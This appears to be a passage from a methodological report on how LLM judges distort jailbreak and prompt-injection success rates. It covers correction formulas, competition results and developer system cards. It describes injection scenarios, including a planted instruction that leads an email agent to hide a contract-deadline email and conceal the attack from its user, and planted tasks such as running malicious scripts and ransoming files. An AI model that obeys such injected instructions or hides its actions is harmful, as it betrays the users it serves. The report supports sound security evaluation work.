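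Apologies had the largest effect. For each judge, the researchers took the share of pairs in which it chose the apologetic copy and subtracted the share in which it chose the original. The difference was highest for GPT-4 Turbo, at 98 percentage points. It was close to zero for Command R Plus and −49 points for the smaller Command R, which chose the original more often.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two different models and researchers changed the style of one model's answers. An apologetic tone shifted that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. A closing offer of further help shifted it by at most 2 points, although it had moved some judges by 14 to 17 points when the answers were otherwise identical. The order of the answers had a larger effect than either change in style, up to 29 points.

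These judges were choosing the safer of two answers, so the numbers don't translate directly into attack success rates. But a judge that takes an apology as a sign of safety is likely to miss attacks in which the model apologises and then complies.

Comparing a judge with human labels can easily miss its reliance on style. If most of the safe answers in the labeled sample contain an apology, a judge that checks only for apologies will agree with people most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed best with people were not reliably the ones least affected by changes of style.

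They also tried panels of judges that voted. The best panel had three members, chosen partly for their opposing preferences, and was much less sensitive than most single judges. Apologies and the order of the answers still affected its verdicts. The researchers picked its members using results from the same tests, so the panel might do somewhat worse on new data.

### Pinned versions, published prompts and repeated grading

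Pinning a judge to one fixed version of the model prevents a provider's updates from changing the results from month to month. It doesn't remove the variation between runs. All four of Ayyagari's judges kept the same version throughout and still changed some verdicts. A provider can also withdraw a pinned version. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one was withdrawn during the study. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem.

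Publishing the exact prompt, the pass mark and the code that processes the scores lets other people apply the same standard. Zhang recommends releasing the prompt and the name of the judge model, and suggests benchmarks could report the range of results over several wordings. A published prompt can still be bad, but readers can see its flaws, such as accepting "any relevant information".

Repeated grading both measures and reduces the noise. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and results from more than one judge. A second judge will usually be more informative than a sixth run of the first. Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a gap between two models as decisive when it is smaller than the change in scores from switching between reasonable judges or standards.

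A second judge also shows which responses are disputed. GPT-5.5 and Opus, for example, disagreed on 26 conversations, which a person could read in an afternoon to settle which judge was right about each. The person should also read some of the responses on which the judges agreed, because both judges may have made the same mistake.

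## How judge errors change the reported success rate

If an evaluator knows how often a judge model makes each kind of mistake, for instance from an audit against human labels, the effect on the attack success rate (ASR) is a matter of arithmetic. Let a be the true success rate. The judge marks a share TPR (its true positive rate) of the real successes as successes, and also a share FPR (its false positive rate) of the real failures. Therefore

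$$\text{expected ASR} = \mathrm{TPR} \times a + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for attacks with one response per goal. For a judge with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 12%, the results are:

| True success rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 44% | 44% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 100% | 85% |

The judge overstates the success rate of attacks that rarely work and understates the success rate of attacks that usually work. Its false positives and false negatives cancel when the true success rate, a, equals FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 0.12/0.27, or 44%. For an example judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the errors cancel at 75%. A judge can therefore get the total number of successes right while misjudging many individual responses, which is why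 *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* advises against validating a judge by its total alone.

If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, the expected gap between their reported success rates is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the judge in the table, a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 7.3 points. The order of the two systems stays the same unless noise reverses it.

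### Unequal errors across systems

Judges often don't have the same error rates on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected ASR is 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
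|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 0.46 |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.60 |

The judge labels attacks on system B as successful more readily, so B looks 14 points less safe. This can happen even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems, because accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, while the attack success rate (ASR) depends on each separately.

Judge error rates can differ between target models and between attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which both of their judges often misclassified as harmful but rarely did with other models' safe responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which append strings of nonsense characters may produce more of the confused, made-up answers that trigger false positives. They recommend reporting a judge's performance separately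 for each target system and each attack, which jailbreak studies rarely do.

### Correcting a measured rate

Solving the formula for a gives

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

If the judge has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 12%, a measured ASR of 30% gives a corrected ASR of (0.30 − 0.12)/(0.85 − 0.12) = 0.18/0.73, or about 25%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, where the measured rate is the share of people who test positive and the true rate is the share who have the disease.

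The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the evaluator has only estimated TPR and FPR, usually from a few hundred human labels. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the judge grades n responses and marks a share r as successes, and people have separately labeled m₁ real successes and m₀ real failures. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

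$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + a^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

The first term shrinks as the judge grades more responses, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. In simulations with 1,000 graded responses and 200 human labels, slightly adjusted intervals based on this variance contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel.

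Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen responses and find about 50 real successes. The judge grades another 1,000 responses and marks 30% as successes. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for three ways of estimating the true success rate of 25%.

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±6.0 |
| The judge's 1,000 verdicts, corrected for TPR and FPR | ±7.4 |
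| Human labels and judge's verdicts combined | ±4.7 |

The corrected rate is less precise than the rate from the human labels alone. Its margin would be ±6.3 even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on human preferences between chatbot answers, and the human labels alone were also more precise than the correction for all seven. Their formula implies that, for a judge with equal false positive and false negative rates, the correction can be more precise only if both rates are below about 15%.

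The third method is a version of prediction-powered inference called PPI++. It starts with the success rate in the human-labeled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the large set and its rate on the labeled sample. PPI++ chooses the fraction that minimises the variance, so a poor judge has little influence. Its drawback is that the labels must come from the test in question, whereas the correction for TPR and FPR can reuse labels from an earlier test if the judge's error rates are the same in both.

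### When correction makes the result worse

Borrowed error rates can make a false difference larger. In the example with two equally safe systems, if the evaluator had used the average error rates for both, a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, the corrected success rates would be 62% and 38%. The false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, here 0.6, which enlarges every error, including any from using the wrong rates.

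*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case in real data, though the test used biology questions rather than attacks. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (TPR − FPR = 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

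Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to show which model was ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points was just above the true difference.

Even when the error rates come from the right model, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the measured ASR if TPR and FPR are close, because the formula divides by their difference. The smallest judge that Gao tested, Qwen2.5-3B, had a TPR of 5.9% and an FPR of about 0.6%. The difference is 0.053, so a one-point change in the measured ASR would move the corrected rate by about 19 points. If TPR and FPR are equal, the verdicts contain no information about which attacks succeeded, and the formula divides by zero.

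*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls TPR − FPR the discrimination gap and warns that high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gap. For example, Llama Guard had an accuracy of 78% on the JailMeter responses but a recall of zero.

The formula sometimes gives a negative success rate, which is impossible. For example, a measured ASR of 5% with an FPR of 12% gives a corrected rate of −10%. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero, which is reasonable if chance could explain them. If the test is large, however, a more likely explanation is that the judge's FPR on these responses is not 12%.

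Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, with an interval, and checking whether it differs between models before using one set of error rates for both. Shared error rates can still bias the result even when the interval for the difference includes zero. In a second comparison, on mathematics questions, TPR − FPR did not clearly differ between two practically equal models, but correcting with shared error rates still put one of them 6 to 9 points ahead, depending on the judge.

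### Checking a published margin of error

*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde et al., 2026) reports its judge's error rates and estimates their effect on its results, which few jailbreak papers do. The attack converses with the target for up to eight turns and has up to three tries at each goal. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, labels each reply as no violation, a violation or a severe violation. The paper estimates that the judge has an FPR of about 12% and misses about 15% of violations, and concludes that the ASR has a margin of error of about ±0.025.

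With those error rates, the bias in the ASR is 0.12 − 0.27a, where a is the true success rate. The bias stays within ±0.025 only if a is between about 0.35 and 0.54, which corresponds to a reported rate between 0.38 and 0.51. Only one of the 12 rates reported for the attack is in that range.

The ±0.025 margin seems to come from an arithmetic mistake in the appendix. Rahman and colleagues put the attack's average ASR of 0.706 into the correction formula and report the result as about 0.70, but (0.706 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12 − 0.15) is about 0.80. They then give a range of 0.68 to 0.73 for the true rate, centered on 0.705. If the formula applied, the judge would have understated the attack's success by about 10 points.

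The range is also too narrow for so little data. The error rates come from 279 labeled samples, including 122 real violations. Of the 157 non-violations, 15 were false positives, a rate of 9.6%, which they rounded up to 12% to be cautious. With the unrounded rates, the corrected ASR is 0.81, and uncertainty in the error rates alone gives a margin of about ±7 points.

I would not replace 0.706 with 0.80, though.

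The error rates cover violations of any severity, but the ASR counts only severe ones. The annotators did not resolve their disagreements about severity. The error rates are also per verdict, while the ASR counts a goal as reached if any of up to 24 verdicts is "severe".

Rahman and colleagues argue that their comparisons are sound because every gap exceeds 0.025. The smallest gap, between their attack and an earlier one called X-Teaming, is 0.034. If the judge had the same error rates on both attacks, then under the simple formula its errors would shrink the true gap without reversing it, so no such margin would be needed. If the error rates differed, the bias could easily exceed 0.025. Rahman and colleagues state that all methods used the same judge, but they also describe keeping X-Teaming's own GPT-4o scorer and converting its five-point scores to their three levels. If GPT-4o decided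 which X-Teaming attacks succeeded, the error rates of GPT-OSS-20B can't be used to estimate the error in that result.

### False positives over many attempts

Judge errors have a larger effect on any-of-k rates, which count a goal as reached if any attempt works. Suppose an attack never reaches a goal, and the judge has an independent chance FPR of wrongly marking each response as a success. The chance of at least one false success in k attempts is

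$$1-(1-\mathrm{FPR})^k$$

If a judge has a false positive rate of 12% per response and its errors are independent, it has a 72% chance of reporting at least one false success in 10 failed attempts. If an attack really succeeds on 30% of goals within 10 attempts, the reported rate would be about 80%, because the judge would detect nearly all of the real successes and wrongly count 72% of the other goals as successes. With 10,000 attempts, even a false positive rate of 0.1% makes a false success almost certain.

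Judge errors are rarely independent in practice. At the other extreme, the judge might misclassify every response to 12% of the goals and none of the responses to the rest, and the false success rate would stay at 12% regardless of the number of attempts. The response-level FPR therefore doesn't determine how many goals are wrongly counted as successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks one response out of many.

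*ATTCK-R* has this problem too. Rahman and colleagues estimate that the judge wrongly reports a severe violation about 5% of the time, and conclude that about 95% of their reported successes are genuine. But one severe verdict at any turn counts as a success. If the errors were independent, an attack that never reached its goal would be marked as a success 21% of the time over 4.5 turns, the average length they use, and 71% of the time over 24. Neither figure is the share of reported successes that are false, which also depends on how many goals the attack really reached. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that errors are probably correlated, and that a wrong verdict can change what the attack does next, because the attacker sees the verdict after every turn.

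*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how much judge errors can affect the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest ASR according to the judge. When the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack, Best-of-N fell from first place to last.

One remedy for false positives is to collect several positive verdicts for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If each positive verdict has an independent 25% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 25% with one verdict, 76% with five and 94% with ten. However, if the judge's positive verdicts are always right for a quarter of the goals and always wrong for the rest, the chance stays at 25% regardless of the number of verdicts. An attack with 10,000 attempts can also collect ten false positives on a goal it never reaches.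 The extra verdicts are most useful if a person then reads the responses.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies a precision correction to each goal, using up to 100 human labels per attack. For one attack-target pair, the judge marked only 65 responses as successes, so people could read them all. The correction lowered that pair's ASR from 0.367 to 0.117.

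For the other combinations, the study estimated precision from a sample. This makes the corrected ASR slightly too low on average, because overestimating precision raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For example, if a goal has three positive verdicts and the true precision is 50%, the chance of at least one real success is 87.5%. If the estimated precision is 30% half the time and 70% the other half, the average result is 81.5%.

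### Correcting for precision alone

Multiplying the ASR by precision removes the false positives but doesn't restore the successes the judge missed. For single responses, the result is TPR × a, which is below the true rate unless the judge detects every success. Gao recommends this correction for judges that flag too many responses as successful attacks, and notes that it doesn't fix low recall (another name for the TPR). The table shows the corrected rates for the four judges in that study, where people labeled 45% of the responses as harmful.

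| Judge | Reported ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the classifier, which flags 97% of the harmful responses. For the other three judges, it moves the rate slightly further from the truth. Dividing the last column by each judge's recall would give 45% for every judge, but only because precision and recall were measured on these same responses.

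Precision also transfers badly between tests. The hypothetical judge from the start of the report, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, had a precision of 67% when the true success rate was 10%. If the true rate in another test were 50%, the judge would report an ASR of 47.5%, and multiplying that by the old precision would give a "corrected" ASR of 32%. Correcting for TPR and FPR would give 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the correction for TPR and FPR stayed unbiased as long as both rates were the same in the two tests. A new attack or target model can change those rates too.

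*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects its ranking of attacks using only precision, because people labeled only responses that the judge had marked as harmful. The correction could therefore lower an attack's ASR but never raise it. If the judge missed more real successes for some attacks than for others, the corrected order could also be wrong.

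## Comparing success rates across papers, competitions and developer reports

Correcting for judge errors can make a single attack success rate (ASR) more accurate, but two accurate rates may still measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one survive for three years. If one of those figures covered two years instead of three, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part. Jailbreak studies have made similar comparisons, including one between the best of 392 responses and a single response.

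### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are comparable and relevant to the researchers' claim. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately. If a judge's error rates differ between two models, the comparison fails the second condition even when it meets the first.

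To check either condition, a reader has to know what a rate is supposed to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues propose spelling this out in a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion, s, gives the true answer to whether a response to a given request is undesirable. A judge model only approximates it.
- The goal distribution, 𝒟, describes which harmful requests are of interest and how common each one is. The requests in a test should be a sample from it.
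- The conditions, 𝒞, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target model or has to use a different one.

The evaluator also has to choose how to combine the attempts. If success means that any of k attempts works, the quantity to estimate is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} s(R_j; P) = 1\right]$$

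where P is a request drawn from 𝒟 and R₁ to R_k are the model's responses to k attempts under the conditions 𝒞. Changing s, 𝒟, 𝒞 or k gives a different α, and two ASRs that estimate different α's can differ even if the models are equally safe.

Chu and colleagues' 160 requests are a poor sample of attack goals because some of them are harmless. The baseline ASRs were 0.31 to 0.52 across all 16 categories of request, but reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, including adult content. One request in that category asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which is harmless to answer.

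Chu and colleagues reported jailbreak success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities, and noted that OpenAI explicitly prohibits these. Chouldechova and colleagues consider this misleading because nearly all of the political requests were borderline or harmless.

Harmless requests can also hide differences between models. Suppose 30% of the requests in a test are harmless and two models answer all of them. If one model complies with 2% of the harmful requests and the other with 10%, their ASRs are 31% and 37%, even though the second model is five times as likely to comply with a harmful request.

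### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Competitions avoid one weakness of fixed tests, because the attackers can respond to the model in front of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them for this reason, particularly for models that already resist the known attacks. (Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

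Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition, called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since replaced both.

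The paper's overall success rate of 3.2% is per attempt, but most attempts never reached a judge. Participants read the agent's response to each attack and then decided whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. An attack that worked counts as a failure if the participant did not notice its success and did not submit it.

### How concealment changes the rate

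The Arena's success criterion is stricter than AgentDojo's. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted instruction tells the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack succeeds only if the agent does both and its reply to the user shows no sign of the attack.

A programmed check detects the harmful tool call, and a judge model scores the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always include concealment. Each score must exceed 7, a threshold that Dziemian and colleagues chose from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune on this data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both the check and the judge, seven used only the check, and two used only the judge.

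Requiring concealment lowered the success rates and changed how the models compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge, which gives its 8.5% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions passed the judge, so its 0.5% success rate implies harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate was therefore about 17 times Opus's with the concealment requirement and about 8 times without it.

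A competition without that requirement would have found rates slightly different from 16% and 2%. Participants wrote their attacks to satisfy both parts of the rule, and some would have written blunter ones if they had not needed to hide anything.

### A rate per attempt when people choose the attempts

In a competition, the success rate per attempt depends partly on what people do after they succeed.

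Suppose two people each fail 99 times before finding an attack that works on the same model. One stops there, with a success rate of 1%. The other submits 20 slightly reworded copies of the attack, all of which work, and finishes with 21 successes in 120 attempts, or 17.5%. The model was equally hard to break in both cases. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks on the same model and scenario only if the text was identical.

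Some participants reused their attacks heavily. One person submitted all 63 attacks in the largest group of nearly identical successes, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The paper's confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow. The ASR for tool-using agents was 4.82%, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, which is about what the formula for independent attempts gives for 90,000 attempts. Resampling by participant would be safer, since a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes.

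Participants could also switch to another model or scenario at any time. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, which kept people from favouring a famous model. But some scenarios were easier than others. Gemini's ASR was 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% when it called tools, so its overall rate depends on how participants divided their time. Three of the models could not process images, so they did not face the computer scenarios.

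The models' settings also differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with extended reasoning ("thinking") on, while most of the others, including Opus 4.5, ran with it off. In a later test on a fixed set of attacks, Kimi K2 had an ASR of 30% with thinking and 35% without, so the setting may shift results by a few points.

Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge the uneven effort but argue that the differences in robustness mostly come from the models. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, the number of attackers did not clearly correlate with the attack success rate, and successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace.

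Their follow-up test seems to support Opus 4.5's first place much more strongly than Gemini 2.5 Pro's last place. They ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against every model, so that participants' choices no longer affected how many attempts each model faced. Opus 4.5 still had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 45%, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier had higher rates, at 53% and 51%.

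The gap also depends on whether we count scenarios or attempts. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini in all 37. Gemini's rate is therefore about 3 times as high by scenario, compared with 17 times by attempt.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages that include beginners' attempts and failed experiments, so an expert with the same information could easily do better than 0.5% per attempt.

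### How developers report prompt injection

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days apart in September 2026. Both include results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions and ran for both companies. The cards also report attacks by automated systems, where their methods differ most.

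OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, itself a model, and reports the share of queries on which the target resisted. That share rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction that is easy to miss in the original figures. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the test may favour Astra over a model not trained on such attacks. These percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes of the earlier model's results.

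Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, to make 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. It gives both figures with and without its prompt injection probes, which inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. For attacks on browser agents, a program in the test environment checks whether the injection worked.

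These details matter because one model can have very different rates in the same card. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ASR of 0% over 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer with extended thinking and no safeguards, the ASR was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Adding safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The 78.6% and 57.1% rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in the later card.

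Results from successive cards are often not comparable either. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the Gray Swan results. It also dropped some older models that participants had attacked directly, since models tend to do worse on attacks written for them. OpenAI retired two of its earlier prompt injection tests because recent models almost never failed them. Gray Swan found that some runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had used thinking because a default setting had changed.

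### Two rates of 8.5%

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 8.5% in the Arena, and GPT-6 Astra had the same ASR on Gray Swan's benchmark. The table lists both with two other results from that benchmark.

| Model and source | Attacks | What the rate counts | Safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arena | Written by people who could adapt them | Each attempt | None added | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 1,810 fixed attacks | Any success in 15 attempts | On | 8.5% |
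| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Anthropic | 1,804 fixed attacks | Any success in 15 attempts | Whatever the public service had | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic | 1,804 fixed attacks | Any success in 15 attempts | General blocking classifiers, no probes | 1.0% |

The first two rates cannot be compared. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 8.5% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, and 8.5% per attempt would become 74% within 15. These conversions are not accurate, because the chance of success varies too much between attacks, but they show that the same percentage can represent very different levels of success. The attacks also differ. Gray Swan selected the benchmark's attacks because they worked on many models, while the Arena's rate includes every failed experiment.

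Comparing Astra's 8.5% with Fable 5.1's 1.0% is much more reasonable. The evaluator, type of attack and number of attempts are the same, and six extra attacks are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The safeguards differ, but Anthropic left out its probes while OpenAI had safeguards enabled, so the difference probably didn't give Fable an advantage.

Some answers in the Fable 5.1 results came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which can answer when one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request. This happened in 23% of the benchmark runs but made no visible difference to the attack success rate. The attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs answered by Opus 4.8 and four times in 5,471 runs answered by Fable 5.1.

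Those counts also show that the 1.0% is based on only five successes. Each of the 37 scenarios had about 190 runs. If a scenario had one success, 15 runs picked at random would include it about 8% of the time, and five such scenarios would give an average of about 1% across all 37. With so few successes, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between roughly 0.3% and 2.5%, which is still well below 8.5%. But Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash differ by only 0.7 points, and I would not rank them on that difference.

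### The same model against a stronger attacker

A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a system will resist attacks developed for it. For example, Anthropic reported an ASR of 0.4% per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Against Shade in 40 coding scenarios, the ASR was 2.68% with thinking on and the probes off. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the ASR in the same 40 scenarios rose to 90.93%.

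The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Fable 5.1 looked less robust than Opus 5 against the older Shade, with an attack success rate of 9.26%, but more robust against the newer one, with a rate of 56.87%. The only part of the threat model that changed was the conditions.

Gray Swan trained both attackers on the scenarios it tested them in, a setup Anthropic calls highly permissive. Real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact system they plan to attack. However, attacks can carry over to new tasks. CAISI's *Technical Blog* reports that red teamers developed attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on others they had set aside. The ASR was 81%, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

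Fable 5.1's coding results are also hard to interpret because the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the first Shade test and about 64% in the second. Every successful attack relied on Opus 4.8's answers. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the second test led to a successful attack.

Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the classifier determined which requests it answered, and the attacks that triggered the classifier may have been the more dangerous ones. For a customer, the relevant figure is 56.87% with the probes off and 12.80% with them on, because the customer gets the whole system, including the older model. To measure how well Fable 5.1 itself resists injections, a researcher would have to run all the attacks on it with the fallback disabled.

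### Averages over unequal harms

Even when two rates meet both conditions, each can average harms of unequal severity. CAISI's 57% ASR is an average over five planted tasks. The agent ran a malicious script far more often than that average, which is alarming because a script can enable many further attacks. Mass theft of the user's files succeeded less often but would do great damage.

These invented results for two agents show how much the average can hide:

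| Planted task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless email to a stranger | 95% | 20% |
| Download and run a malicious script | 30% | 95% |
| Send a stranger the user's two-factor login code | 70% | 70% |
| Send personalised phishing emails to the day's contacts | 70% | 40% |
| Steal and delete files, then demand a ransom | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 57% | 57% |

Most companies would much rather deploy agent A. The average treats the five tasks as equally common and equally harmful, but an attacker who could run a script on the user's computer would have little reason to send a harmless email instead.

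Publishing the success rate for each task alongside the average, as CAISI recommends, lets readers apply their own severity weights. An evaluator could instead weight each task by its expected damage, but the result would depend on estimates that people can reasonably dispute, such as how many stray emails are as bad as one ransom demand. A short note on severity also helps. Anthropic, for example, reports that Fable 5.1's ASR in browser tests without safeguards was 2.64%, and adds that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

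### When one working example is enough

Some red teams do not need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to studies that compare ASRs, and note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof". A team that gets an agent to email out a customer's files has shown that this can happen, whether it took three attempts or 3,000, and the developer can start fixing the problem without knowing how common it is.

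Participants in the Arena found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models. The claim that one model is 17 times as vulnerable as another is less secure than that finding, because it depends on how many attempts participants made and which scenarios they preferred. Dziemian and colleagues also gave each developer the attacks on its own models, which are probably more useful to developers than the percentages.

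Failing to find a working attack is weaker evidence than finding one, because the result depends on how hard and how well people tried. The older version of Shade failed to break Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, despite 200 attempts at each, but the stronger version broke it in all 40.
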